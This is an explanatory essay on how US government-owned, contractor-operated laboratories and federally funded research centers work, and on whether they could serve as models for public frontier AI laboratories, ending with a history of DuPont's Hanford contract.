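# Government-owned, contractor-operated laboratories and FFRDCs as templates for frontier AI

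## What contractor-operated laboratories and FFRDCs are

Since the Second World War, the United States government has paid outside organisations to run some of its most sensitive research. A federal agency, called the sponsor, funds the laboratory, sets its mission, reviews its work and often owns the land, buildings and equipment. A company, university or nonprofit corporation, called the operator, hires the scientists and manages the laboratory under contract. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the first atomic bombs, has worked this way since 1943. The California Institute of Technology runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA on similar terms. Parts of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institute in California, advise the Defense Department under a looser version of the arrangement.

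Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind design frontier AI models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones. They also employ the researchers and decide what to build next. A government that wanted to build such models itself, or to test the companies' models with some authority of its own, would need people it does not employ and perhaps computing equipment it does not own. The US government met a similar need in nuclear physics, radar and missile engineering by using contractor-run laboratories.

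### Owner and operator

At a government-owned, contractor-operated facility, or GOCO, the state owns the site and equipment, and an outside organisation runs them and employs the staff. This arrangement falls between a government arsenal and an ordinary defence contractor. At an arsenal, the state owns the workshops and staffs them with soldiers or civil servants. An ordinary contractor builds aircraft or missiles for the government in its own plants with its own employees.

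Federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a separate label for a contractor-run body that has a long-term relationship with one agency, privileged access to information and a duty to avoid conflicts of interest. The table shows how ownership, operation and FFRDC status combine.

| Institution | Who owns the site and equipment | Who operates it and employs the staff | FFRDC? |
|---|---|---|---|
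| Government arsenal | Government | Government | No |
| Los Alamos National Laboratory | Government | Triad National Security, under contract to the Energy Department | Yes |
| RAND Corporation | RAND | RAND | Only certain divisions |
| Ordinary defence contractor | Mostly the company | The company | No |
| AI company | The company, or a cloud provider that rents it computers | The company | No |

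Because the government owns Los Alamos and hires a contractor to run it, the operator has changed twice while the laboratory stayed in place. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026), the official register, the University of California ran the laboratory until 2006, Los Alamos National Security ran it until 2018, and Triad then took over. Nobody could replace the operator of an AI company in this way, because the organisation and its assets are owned together.

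RAND differs from the other entries in the table. It is a private corporation with its own premises, and the register lists particular divisions, such as Project Air Force, as FFRDCs, rather than RAND as a whole. MITRE, a nonprofit engineering organisation, likewise operates six separate FFRDCs for different sponsors. An FFRDC can therefore be one part of a larger organisation, kept separate from the rest.

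### Why the two terms are not synonyms

The term GOCO describes property, while FFRDC describes a relationship with an agency. The two overlap so heavily at the Energy Department that people often treat them as one, and official publications do too. *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, describes all FFRDCs as "government-owned, contractor-operated research centers". That description is wrong for RAND and for most centers the Defense Department sponsors.

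The Office of Technology Assessment, then Congress's technical advisory body, concluded in *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (1995) that the Defense Department's FFRDCs were not government-owned, contractor-operated laboratories (GOCOs). Of the ten Defense Department FFRDCs at the time, only Lincoln Laboratory, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) operates, occupied much space that the government owned or leased. The Office listed MIT as Lincoln's owner but noted that some people counted the laboratory as government-owned because it stands on government land. Some Energy Department FFRDCs, by contrast, were GOCOs in the full sense.

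Conversely, some GOCO sites are not FFRDCs. At Savannah River in South Carolina, the Energy Department has one contractor for its industrial site and, since December 2020, a different one for the national laboratory. Only the laboratory is on the register of FFRDCs. This is largely because purchasing rules bar FFRDCs from quantity production or manufacturing unless legislation authorises it. A plutonium plant such as wartime Hanford fits the description of a GOCO site but would be a poor fit for an FFRDC.

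Some of the confusion dates from the document that created the name. The centers were called "Federal Contract Research Centers" until November 1967, when a memorandum from the chairman of the Federal Council for Science and Technology renamed them and set out criteria (Gallo, 2026, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, Congressional Research Service). A center had to get at least 70 percent of its money from the federal government, have a relationship of about five years or more with its sponsor, and spend at least $500,000 a year. Most or all of its facilities had to be federally owned or funded by the government under the contract, so a study group in rented offices could qualify if its contract covered the rent.

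An agency can therefore choose contractor operation of a government-owned AI facility and FFRDC status separately. It could own a data center and hire a contractor to run it without creating an FFRDC, or it could sponsor an FFRDC to evaluate AI models without owning any buildings.

### The bargain in the purchasing rules

Section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing, has set the terms for FFRDCs since 1990. A government-wide rewrite is moving these rules to a new subpart, 35.4, posted under the title *FAR Overhaul*, which agrees with the old section on the main points. The Department of War, a secondary name for the Defense Department, told contracting officers to use the new text from 1 February 2026 in its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35* (2026). *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR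 Overhaul Proposed Rules*, by the law firm Wiley (2026), reports that virtually all agencies have adopted such interim texts, and that the formal proposal covering Part 35 appeared on 18 September 2026, with comments due by 19 October.

An agency may have an FFRDC only for a special, long-term research or development need that existing government staff or contractors cannot meet as effectively. A need that once met this condition can stop meeting it. The Office of Technology Assessment described how universities began to teach the methods that the early centers had invented, after which for-profit consultants could sell much the same analysis. An agency that wanted an FFRDC to train frontier AI models would have to explain why the companies already training them could not serve it as well. An FFRDC that tests models seems easier to justify, because a company has an obvious stake in the results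 of tests on its own products.

The center gains access to government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary material, and may work with government employees and use government facilities. In practice, an FFRDC can compare the confidential designs of several rival manufacturers, which none of them would allow a competitor to do.

In exchange, the center must operate in the public interest with objectivity and independence, and must disclose its affairs fully to the sponsor. It must be free of organizational conflicts of interest, meaning situations in which an adviser or tester could gain from the decisions it influences. It also may not compete with private firms for federal contracts, except for the contract to operate an FFRDC. MITRE's primer *FFRDCs* treats this ban as the sharpest difference between the centers and commercial contractors. MITRE operates FFRDCs, so its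 favorable account needs some discounting, but the point about incentives is sound because a body that cannot sell a product has less reason to recommend it.

The bar on competing for federal work applies to the FFRDC but not to its parent organisation, which may bid for other federal work through its other units. An FFRDC may take on work for agencies besides its sponsor when private firms cannot supply it. Under the Department of War text, three research laboratories, including Lincoln, may also answer solicitations for programs that promote research or technology transfer.

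Universities, nonprofits and industrial firms may operate an FFRDC if the center is autonomous or a clearly separate unit of its parent. According to MITRE, the Defense Department accepts only nonprofits. An AI company could therefore in principle operate an FFRDC for the Energy Department, but that policy would bar it from operating one for the Defense Department.

The written agreement between sponsor and center runs for at most five years, and the sponsor may renew it for up to five more at a time. Renewals can extend the relationship for decades. Gallo notes that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964. These long relationships are deliberate policy, on the theory that continuity attracts good people and lets them learn the sponsor's problems in depth. Before each renewal, the sponsor must review whether the need persists, whether other sources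 could meet it, whether the center is cost-effective and whether it has kept its objectivity. The rules do not require an outside reviewer, so the center is judged by the same agency that pays for its advice and may have disliked some of it.

The Defense Department sponsors 15 university affiliated research centers. These centers resemble FFRDCs, but they must belong to a university and include education in their mission, and they have more freedom to compete for contracts.

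### Three types, and their present size

The government sorts FFRDCs into three types by what they do. Research and development laboratories, such as Los Alamos and Lincoln, invent and prototype new technology. Study and analysis centers, such as RAND's Project Air Force and the Center for Naval Analyses, advise on policy and strategy. Systems engineering and integration centers help an agency specify, choose and test complicated systems that other companies build, as the Aerospace Corporation does for the Air Force. Gallo counts 26 laboratories, 10 study centers and 5 systems engineering centers.

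An "FFRDC for AI" could mean any of the three types. A laboratory would train models or do research on them. A study center would advise officials about models and would need few computers. A systems engineering center would write requirements for models that companies supply and check whether the models meet them. This last type comes closest to what people usually mean by an independent testing body.

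As of February 2026, 12 agencies sponsored or co-sponsored 41 centers; the Energy Department accounted for 16 and the Defense Department for 10. By Gallo's figures, the federal government funded over $31 billion of research and development at the centers in fiscal year 2024. The centers' share of all federally funded research and development rose from 5 percent in 1953 to 17 percent in 2024.

Growth has since stalled. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics puts total spending in fiscal 2025 at $31.8 billion, of which $31.3 billion was federal. Total spending rose a third of one percent from the year before, but fell about 2 percent after inflation. Twelve centers spent more than $1 billion each and together accounted for four-fifths of the total.

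FFRDCs vary widely in size. In 2025, Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons, spent $4.7 billion, Los Alamos spent $4.1 billion, and the Science and Technology Policy Institute spent about $8 million, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers*. Nonprofits and universities run most FFRDCs, but the four centers listed there as industry-administered (Sandia, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and a cancer laboratory in Maryland) spent $11.8 billion, or 37 percent of the total for all FFRDCs.

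### Why the government hired outsiders

Before 1940 the federal government funded little scientific research outside agriculture, and what it did fund during the First World War was done almost entirely in government and military laboratories. During the Second World War, according to *The Rise of Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (Dale and Moy, 2000), a history from Sandia, federal agencies signed research contracts worth about $500 million with universities and companies, in addition to the $2 billion that went to the atomic bomb project. Several of the groups that did this work became the first FFRDCs.

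Lincoln Laboratory dates from 1951, although Gallo gives it as an example of a wartime foundation. MIT's wartime radar work took place in an earlier body, the Radiation Laboratory, and the Office of Technology Assessment notes a gap between the two. Lincoln's founders built on a wartime model in peacetime, for air defence, which makes it a better precedent for AI than a wartime laboratory that simply continued after the war.

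After the war, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that inherited the bomb project, had clear legal authority to take its contractors' laboratories in-house. Dale and Moy say a principal reason it did not was that most of the scientists did not want to be soldiers or civil servants. They preferred universities and industry, where they had more freedom and better salaries. Contracting let the government get around its own pay scales and hiring procedures, which for the most part did not apply to a contractor's employees.

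The House Appropriations Committee complained that contracts with nonprofits were often "merely a subterfuge to avoid the restrictions of civil service salary scales". The description was fair, since the Office of Technology Assessment says the pay gap was intentional at the outset. The Office also says that federal employees and center staff came to work side by side on the same project at very different salaries, and that many people came to see the centers as an expensive way to get government work done. Congress capped the Defense Department's spending on its centers in 1964. The number of FFRDCs peaked at 74 in 1969 and fell to 39 by 1976.

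Besides pay, a second motive was independence. A civil servant or an officer may find it hard to pass judgment on equipment that a superior ordered, and an outside body is a little freer to say that the equipment does not work. This motive matters more for study and systems engineering centers than for a laboratory that designs weapons, and it would matter a great deal for anyone testing AI models that officials are keen to buy.

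The original complaint about government hiring still applies. Peck (2026), in *The Pentagon's research infrastructure is 'deteriorating,' study finds*, reports that slow and difficult hiring, a backlog of security clearances and a shortage of money for buildings still hamper Pentagon research. A contractor can avoid the hiring problem, but its staff also need clearances for secret work, and the government pays for the buildings at a GOCO.

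### Control, security and talent

Any version of this model for AI has to pass three tests. One is whether the sponsor controls the mission, meaning that it can decide what the laboratory works on and can tell good work from bad. The purchasing rules require the government to have enough expertise of its own to evaluate an FFRDC. But an agency often hires an operator because it lacks experts, so it may struggle to judge the work.

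Security here means whether the arrangement keeps its secrets. In AI the most valuable secret is usually the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model and needs only computers to run it, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still needs plutonium. Secrecy also affects who will do the work. The Office of Technology Assessment found that classified work conflicted with universities' wish for open inquiry, and that this pushed FFRDCs away from campuses and towards independent nonprofits.

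The model exists to recruit talent, which may be the hardest of the three for AI. The early laboratories had to offer physicists salaries closer to those in universities or industry than the civil service could. An AI laboratory would have to compete with AI companies for staff, and a contractor's freedom from federal pay scales does not help much unless the sponsor will also fund competitive salaries.

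## Deciding what the government would own, and what it would cost

An agency that wanted a contractor-operated AI laboratory would have to decide how much of it to own. It could own only the land under the data center and leave the rest to a company, or it could own everything, including the finished model. A frontier AI laboratory needs land, electricity, a data center, chips, training software, and people who know how to use them together, and it produces model weights. The kind of power the government gained would depend on which parts it owned.

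### From land to know-how

Land is the easiest part for the government to supply, because the Energy Department has large former nuclear sites with water, power lines and room to build. As a landlord, the government could collect rent and write conditions into the lease, such as security rules, but it would not normally choose what the tenant's computers do. If it also owned the power station, it could stop a project by switching off the electricity, but this would not help it redirect the project.

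If the government owned the data center too, it could decide who enters, build to the standards required for classified work, and change operators without moving the machines. But a tenant that brings its own chips can remove them, leaving the government with an expensive building and no chips.

Owning the chips, the specialised processors that train and run models, would give the government influence over the research itself, because the owner decides which projects get computing time. It could reserve some chips for safety research, or halt a training run that worried it. But it would still depend on private suppliers. In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, September 2024), Sitaraman and Pascal describe an industry with one chipmaker and three big cloud companies. Lockwood answers in *A critique of the call for public AI* that rival chip designers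 exist, but adds that they all rely on the factories of Taiwan's TSMC. The government would also have to keep buying chips, since each generation soon falls behind the next.

Much of the training software is already free. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who has worked on government and commercial systems, cites PyTorch, an open-source toolkit that a neutral foundation manages and that government programmers can use and improve. But each company also has valuable private code and records, which cover how it picks training data, keeps thousands of chips working together and tests the results. Without these, the government might own a model it could not reproduce.

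Owning the weights gives the most direct control over a finished model. The government could run the model on its own computers, study its inner workings and decide who may use it, and no supplier could withdraw it. A licensed copy would give the government some of this control while leaving the company free to sell the same model elsewhere. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, point out that frontier models lose their value within months, when newer ones appear. Unless the government could also make new models, the one it had would soon be obsolete.

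Nobody can own the staff's know-how, because employees can resign and take it with them. At a GOCO laboratory, the government's only means of securing that know-how would be its contract with the operator. The government could require the laboratory to document its methods, but researchers' sense of which experiments are worth running is hard to write down.

The government has plenty of land, but land gives it the least control over frontier AI. The chips, model weights and people that give it the most control are expensive, short-lived or impossible to own. By contrast, a nuclear reactor or weapons site stayed useful for decades.

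### What the Energy Department owns now

The Energy Department owns supercomputers at its contractor-operated laboratories and has organised its main AI programme, the Genesis Mission, around them. President Trump launched the mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 to double American scientific productivity in ten years. The administration presents it as this generation's Manhattan Project, according to *The Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

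The comparison is loose, because the wartime project put most of its effort into making one weapon, while Genesis spreads money over hundreds of research projects. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) put the first year's total at 297 projects in October. Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 projects, on subjects including fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*, 2026).

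The American Institute of Physics reported at the launch of Genesis that the mission's shared platform would run on the national laboratories' supercomputers, and that its users would train "scientific foundation models" and build AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research. The government owns these machines and contractors run them, which makes Genesis the nearest thing to a GOCO programme for AI. But its models are for science, and companies still build the most capable general-purpose models.

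The budget is also modest by the industry's standards. Washenko (2026), in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, notes that several agencies are contributing to the $5 billion. AIP found that the first awards included programmes the department had opened in 2024, before the mission began. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reports that Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the mission, has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to it. Whether or not he is right, any larger programme, including a public AI laboratory, would compete with the department's physics and chemistry research for existing funds unless Congress provides new money.

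The laboratories also work directly with AI companies. Los Alamos announced a partnership with OpenAI in January 2025, and MITRE (2025) says the government should expand it. In such a partnership, the company keeps its models, so the laboratory can use a frontier model but gains no control over how the company trains the next one.

The largest AI projects on Energy Department land have yet another structure. In April 2025 the department identified 16 of its sites as suitable for data centers, and it later invited private developers to four of them, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). A separate project is under way at Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment complex in southern Ohio. The table shows the status of the four sites with recent news.

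| Site | Latest position in 2026 | Private companies' part |
|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | OpenAI announced its lease in August | SB Energy will own and operate the campus, and OpenAI will lease most of it |
| Paducah, Kentucky | The department announced its partners in July, with completion due in 2031 | Brookfield will develop and operate the data center, and NextEra will own its power supply |
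| Savannah River, South Carolina | NNSA chose a company in July to negotiate a lease | Amentum would develop a 1-gigawatt data center |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | In August the department turned down all proposals for the time being | None yet |

Portsmouth is by far the biggest. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) describes 8 gigawatts of computing on a mixture of private and federal land. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, will build and own the data center. Nvidia will be the only chip supplier and has guaranteed part of the financing. Axios gives the length of OpenAI's lease as 10 years, while SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (2026) and Law360's *2 Firms Guide Ohio Uranium Site Data Center Development* give 20 years.

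OpenAI's lease is with SB Energy, which needs its own agreement with the government for the federal part of the site. Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* reports that in late August the department was still working to complete and sign its leases at Portsmouth and Paducah, and that it gave this as its reason for setting Oak Ridge aside. One of the Oak Ridge plots includes the site of K-25, a plant that enriched uranium for the first atomic bombs.

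These sites were once GOCO facilities, but in the new projects private companies will lease the land from the government and own the buildings and machines. If the Energy Department became unhappy with OpenAI's work in Ohio, it could not bring in another operator to continue with the same chips and models. It was able to do this at Los Alamos, where a new operator took over the nuclear work. In Ohio, it could at most rely on the terms of the ground lease.

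### Proposals to own more

MITRE's plan would add the least to what the government already has. In a May 2025 submission to the White House science office, MITRE proposed "Federal Frontier Labs", where AI companies, universities and agencies would work together. The companies would keep developing general-purpose models, while the laboratories would adapt those models for federal use and train specialised ones on government data that companies cannot access, in fields such as health, defence and intelligence. The laboratories would also look for alternatives to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

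MITRE suggested buying ready-made computing units from commercial suppliers, which it thought the government could install within 12 months of authorisation. MITRE, which operates FFRDCs itself, also said that FFRDCs and national laboratories could start such work. The plan is still practical because the government already has federal data that the companies lack, but it would leave the government dependent on those companies for the underlying models.

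Sitaraman and Pascal want to end that dependence. Under their version of "public AI", the government would own and run data centers and train models with its own staff, alongside private industry. They also want rules like those for public utilities, such as a ban on one company controlling both a cloud platform and the models that run on it. They worry that a supplier could raise prices once an agency cannot switch, or refuse service over a political disagreement. They also think officials should be the first to encounter a dangerously capable model, inside a classified facility, because executives would have commercial reasons to release it.

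They found that earlier federal programmes were not truly public by this standard. The National AI Research Resource, a pilot scheme that gives academics access to computing, relied on companies for much of that computing. A contractor developed a Defense Department platform for building AI models, which ran on a private cloud. Genesis would do better on ownership of the machines but would still fail their test of public operation, as any GOCO laboratory would.

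Schneier and Sanders go furthest. They argue that if OpenAI and Anthropic fail in the financial markets, the government should take them over and split each in two. Model development would become something like a national laboratory, answerable to Congress. The computing would become a locally or regionally owned utility with strictly regulated prices. The public could then limit training to what its benefits justified, instead of paying for rival companies to duplicate each other's training runs.

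The government could buy the companies cheaply after a collapse, but that would be a bad time to try to keep their staff together. Schneier and Sanders would match pay to the civil service and let dissatisfied employees leave, so in this respect their model is closer to a government arsenal than to Los Alamos.

Other politicians want the government to own company shares instead of laboratories. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50 percent public stake in the large AI companies. *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, published by CEI, a free-market group, quotes President Trump saying in June 2026 that his and Sanders's economic views are not far apart in some respects. The Cato Institute (2026), which opposes the idea, thinks Sanders wants redistribution and control while Trump is more interested in dealmaking. A half share could give the government a decisive vote in a company's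 plans, but the company would still have other shareholders to satisfy and products to sell.

The government might also get much of what it wants through regulation, without owning anything. It could require AI companies to report on their work, vet their customers, secure their model weights to a set standard or limit the computing power they use, and it could tighten these rules as its security concerns grew. Regulation would avoid the difficulty of separating an AI division from a corporation such as Google, whose products are built around it. It seems more likely than ownership as long as officials see AI mainly as a commercial technology with some military uses. If they came to believe that a company was close to building something far more capable than people, the legal and financial obstacles to a takeover would deter them much less. Rules are also a poor way to get good research out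 of a company that would rather do something else, even though they can stop it from releasing a model.

### The case against public laboratories

In a June 2026 essay for R Street, a free-market think tank, Thierer rejects both outright nationalisation and government shareholdings. He argues that officials would replace competition with political choices about which companies and technical approaches to support. In his view, companies would then court politicians instead of customers, and the United States would lose the private initiative that keeps it ahead of other countries. He also fears that a government with power over AI models would use that power to control what people can read and say.

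Government ownership can lead to political interference. The Trump administration, for example, used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. An official or a member of Congress might keep a useless data center open for the same reason, and a GOCO laboratory would be exposed to this pressure because it has a fixed site and thousands of local jobs.

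The rest of Thierer's case depends on how much the government takes over. One public laboratory among several private ones does not end competition, although it could hurt the companies if it drew away scarce researchers and chips. His point about speech is a serious objection to the plan by Schneier and Sanders, under which a public body would run the assistants that millions of people use, but a weak objection to a closed laboratory that tests models or does classified research.

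An opinion piece in The Hill, which OODA Loop excerpted, cites the Atomic Energy Commission as a warning. After 1946 the Commission owned the country's nuclear plants and laboratories, and it put weapons ahead of cheap electricity. That description is fair, but the laboratories were doing what their owner wanted. An AI laboratory with a military sponsor will probably do military work too, whatever its founders say about medicine or climate.

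Lockwood's objections are more practical. He thinks hiring and keeping staff is the biggest obstacle, and that money alone would not solve it because good engineers also want a clear mission and a workplace that rewards them. He calls it intractable for the government to match the largest AI companies model for model. In his experience, government supercomputers were also less reliable than commercial ones. As of 2024, he was still waiting to see a laboratory train a trillion-parameter model to completion on a leading machine, rather than run a few steps and publish a paper.

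He also asks what would happen to a public data center when Congress fails to pass a budget. A company loses a lot of money if its chips sit idle for even a few days. During one such lapse, Lockwood worked for a contractor that kept paying him until the politicians reached an agreement. Contractor operation therefore eases the problem for staff, at least for a while, but someone still has to pay for the electricity. Congress could do more by appropriating money for several years at once.

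Much of this counts against Sitaraman and Pascal's wish to bring the work inside government, but little of it counts against the GOCO model, which Lockwood defends. He cites Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where UT-Battelle is the operating contractor and other companies build the computers, as proof that the government can provide national computing without owning every layer or employing everyone. He is less convincing when he dismisses the danger of dependence. He doubts that a major technology company would ever withhold an important service over politics. Sitaraman and Pascal had pointed to Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite network during the war in Ukraine, and Lockwood replies that Musk is not an agent of the government, which more or less concedes their point.

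### The price of a public laboratory

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $740 billion of capital spending that year (*Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*). That is about 24 times what the federal government spent on research at all FFRDCs in fiscal 2024.

The comparison gives a sense of scale but exaggerates what a public laboratory would need. The four companies' spending covers far more than frontier training. It includes computers they rent to other businesses or use to serve existing users, as well as Amazon's warehouses. A laboratory with no customers could do without most of this.

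The cost of one frontier training programme would be a better guide, but it depends heavily on what is counted. The final run is only part of it, because researchers first train many smaller models to find out what works, and some large runs fail. A company that trains a model for three months can charge the project for three months' use of the chips and then use them for other work, but a government that buys the chips must pay the full price upfront.

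The Paducah project allows a rough estimate of that starting price. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) gives a figure of more than $100 billion for a 1.8-gigawatt campus with its own gas-fired generation and batteries, or about $56 billion per gigawatt. The announcement gives no breakdown, so the share for chips is unclear. A laboratory that bought its electricity from the grid could save the cost of the power plant.

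At that rate, a government-owned campus of one gigawatt, the size planned for Savannah River, would cost nearly as much as two years of federal research funding for all the country's FFRDCs combined, or more than 13 times what Los Alamos spent in 2025. Building it over five years would cost about $11 billion a year. The entire $5 billion for Genesis would pay for roughly 90 megawatts, about a twentieth of the Paducah campus.

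Buying a leading AI company would cost more still. Schneier and Sanders report talk of trillion-dollar valuations when OpenAI and Anthropic filed in June 2026 to go public. One purchase at that price would equal about 32 years of federal FFRDC research funding, which helps explain why their plan begins with a crash.

Sitaraman and Pascal respond to worries about expense by citing the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and the internet. Those cases show that the government can pay for very large projects it considers urgent, but none required it to outspend an established private industry that was already building the same thing. A public laboratory with a narrower job, such as testing models or training specialised ones, would not have to outspend the AI companies. It could rent chips for occasional large runs and license weights from the companies, but it would then depend on them for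 both.

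## Hiring an industrial company: DuPont at Hanford

In 1942 the US Army wanted to make plutonium, an artificial metal that could fuel an atomic bomb, and needed someone to run the work. It turned to the chemical manufacturer E. I. du Pont de Nemours and Company (DuPont), which designed, built and ran the government-owned plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, for a fee of one dollar. The government promised to pay DuPont's costs and bear its losses.

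### Recruiting a reluctant company

The scientists who understood plutonium worked at the Metallurgical Laboratory, a government-funded research group at the University of Chicago, and had never built a factory. The Army first chose the engineering firm Stone and Webster to build one, but in September 1942 the Chicago scientists complained that its people lacked the necessary experience. General Leslie Groves, who took charge of the bomb project that month, agreed. He favoured DuPont because it designed and built its own plants, so the Army would not have to coordinate several contractors or tell them all the secret.

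Groves involved DuPont gradually. The company lent engineers to Chicago that summer and agreed on 3 October to help design a chemical separation plant, both times without learning what the work was for. When Groves told its executives the purpose at the end of October, they protested that they knew no physics and that the project seemed beyond human ability. A DuPont team then spent three days in Chicago and found serious difficulties, but nothing that made the work impossible.

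DuPont next suggested that the government compare plutonium production with two other ways of making bomb fuel before committing itself. Three of the five people who made the comparison were DuPont employees. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, appointing them was one of the ways Groves tried to entice the company into a larger role. Today, advising on a programme and then receiving the contract for it would raise an obvious conflict of interest, although DuPont was not seeking the work.

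DuPont had good reasons to hesitate. After the First World War, critics had called it a "merchant of death" for selling gunpowder to the Allies at a large profit. It already had as much war work as it could easily handle. Nobody knew whether the plant would work, and an accident might devastate the surrounding area. Walter Carpenter, DuPont's president, later called the possible losses "cataclysmic" in recollections that appear in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*.

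Groves answered with three military arguments, according to his memoir, which is excerpted on the blog Isegoria. He said that Germany and its allies might soon have their own plutonium or bomb-grade uranium, that the only defence against such weapons was the fear of retaliation, and that a bomb ready in time would shorten the war and prevent tens of thousands of American casualties. He thought the last argument counted most with Carpenter. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account from 1945, reports that Groves also told the company that the president, the secretary of war and the Army's chief of staff all considered the work of the utmost importance.

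DuPont signed a preliminary contract on 21 December 1942. Nineteen days earlier Crawford Greenewalt, one of its chemical engineers, had watched the physicist Enrico Fermi start the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, under the stands of the University of Chicago's football stadium. The company agreed to design and build a pilot plant in Tennessee, which the university would operate, and to design, build and operate the full-scale works at Hanford. Each of the three Hanford reactors was to run at 250,000 kilowatts, while the only working reactor at the time, as Smyth points out, could run at 0.2 kilowatts.

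### What each clause solved

DuPont worked under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, a form that both the Army and the company had used before. The government repaid the company's costs and added a fee agreed in advance. The parties could not set a fixed price because DuPont began work long before the design was finished and offered only rough cost estimates.

The repayment clause also let DuPont keep its staff on company salaries, which were one and a half to two and a half times what government technicians or university staff earned for similar work. The company had learned to ask for this in the summer of 1942, when it lent engineers to Chicago and the university, which put them on its own payroll, could not match their usual pay and benefits. DuPont's managers had plenty of other war work to choose from within the firm, and the company thought it unfair to ask them to give up rank and salary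 for Hanford.

Some costs, such as the time of head-office staff, were hard to assign to one project. The government paid an allowance for these costs, based on DuPont's normal accounting and an outside audit, and DuPont had to return whatever it did not spend. Without this rule, DuPont could have profited from the allowance while officially making no profit.

Carpenter wanted no fee, and the contract included one dollar only for legal reasons. The token fee protected DuPont from another charge of profiteering. Groves recalled, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial* (2025), that the government paid the dollar soon after Japan's surrender. Its auditors then noticed that the contract had not run its full term and asked for 33 cents back. TIME's *How to Make a Buck* (1950) instead reported that DuPont had collected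 its dollar only the month before, because the government took so long to terminate the contract.

DuPont also gave up all patent rights. This helped counter the suspicion among some of the Chicago scientists that the company wanted to monopolise atomic energy. It also meant the government could give the plant to another operator without first buying a licence from DuPont.

The most generous clause was the indemnity, in which the government promised to bear losses and legal claims that would otherwise fall on DuPont. The company could not get ordinary insurance because an insurer would have had to share the secret with others to spread the risk, and nobody could say how large an accident might be or when its effects would appear. Groves was thinking of the workers who had painted luminous watch dials around the time of the First World War and fell ill from radiation only years later.

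In September 1943 the government, DuPont and the University of Chicago agreed on a long description of the project, the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*. In it, the government accepted responsibility for harm to lives and property, even if DuPont's own judgment or a mistake by its employees caused the harm. At the company's request, President Roosevelt initialled a letter confirming that the government bore the unusual risks. The government also set aside a fund for smaller claims. DuPont controlled it so that the money would remain available for many years, but the government had to approve each payment.

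Two further clauses limited DuPont's long-term obligations. The government owned everything the plant produced, including the radioactive waste, and DuPont could leave nine months after the war ended. Groves admitted that the combination was unusual, but he persuaded the comptroller general, the government's chief auditor, to accept it because it secured one large firm that could do the whole job.

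### Who decided the design

Each Hanford reactor was a huge block of graphite with aluminium tubes running through it. Operators pushed short cylinders of uranium into the tubes. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which the graphite slows down. Some of the slowed neutrons split more atoms and keep the reaction going, while others turn uranium into plutonium. The reaction produces a great deal of heat, so how fast a reactor can make plutonium depends on how fast its operators can cool it.

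Chicago did the physics research, proposed the essential parts of the process and answered DuPont's questions. DuPont made the engineering decisions, but Chicago had to review and approve the major ones before the company acted.

The choice of coolant shows how this worked. In November 1942 Chicago's first choice was helium gas, and DuPont initially accepted it. Another Chicago group, under the theoretical physicist Eugene Wigner, preferred water and issued a design on 9 January 1943. DuPont's engineers studied both options and adopted Wigner's approach on 16 February. According to Smyth, their main reasons were that high-pressure helium could leak and carry radioactive impurities with it, the large blowers it needed would be hard to get quickly, the uranium would be difficult to load and unload, and the reactor would produce less power per kilogram of uranium. Water made the reactor more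 complicated and might corrode the tubes, but DuPont judged these problems easier to manage.

Physicists had therefore produced both designs, and engineers chose the one they thought they could build. Wigner still complained that DuPont had wasted two months before taking his advice. Greenewalt, who now managed the design work for DuPont, was equally frustrated with the Chicago scientists. He wrote in December 1942 that they had no mechanism for unloading the reactor, no operating manual and no clear idea of what they expected DuPont to do.

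The quarrel became most serious over heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and could replace graphite in a reactor. Wigner wanted to start on a heavy-water reactor at once, in case the graphite ones failed. DuPont thought this would take people away from Hanford. In August 1943 Groves had a committee hear both sides and gave it 33 questions. The committee praised DuPont's work but recommended several heavy-water reactors and a different contractor to build them. Groves approved only a small experimental one, in effect siding with DuPont. Wigner had offered to resign, but he stayed. Dividing authority between scientists and engineers worked at Hanford partly because Groves could settle such arguments and everyone had to accept his decision.

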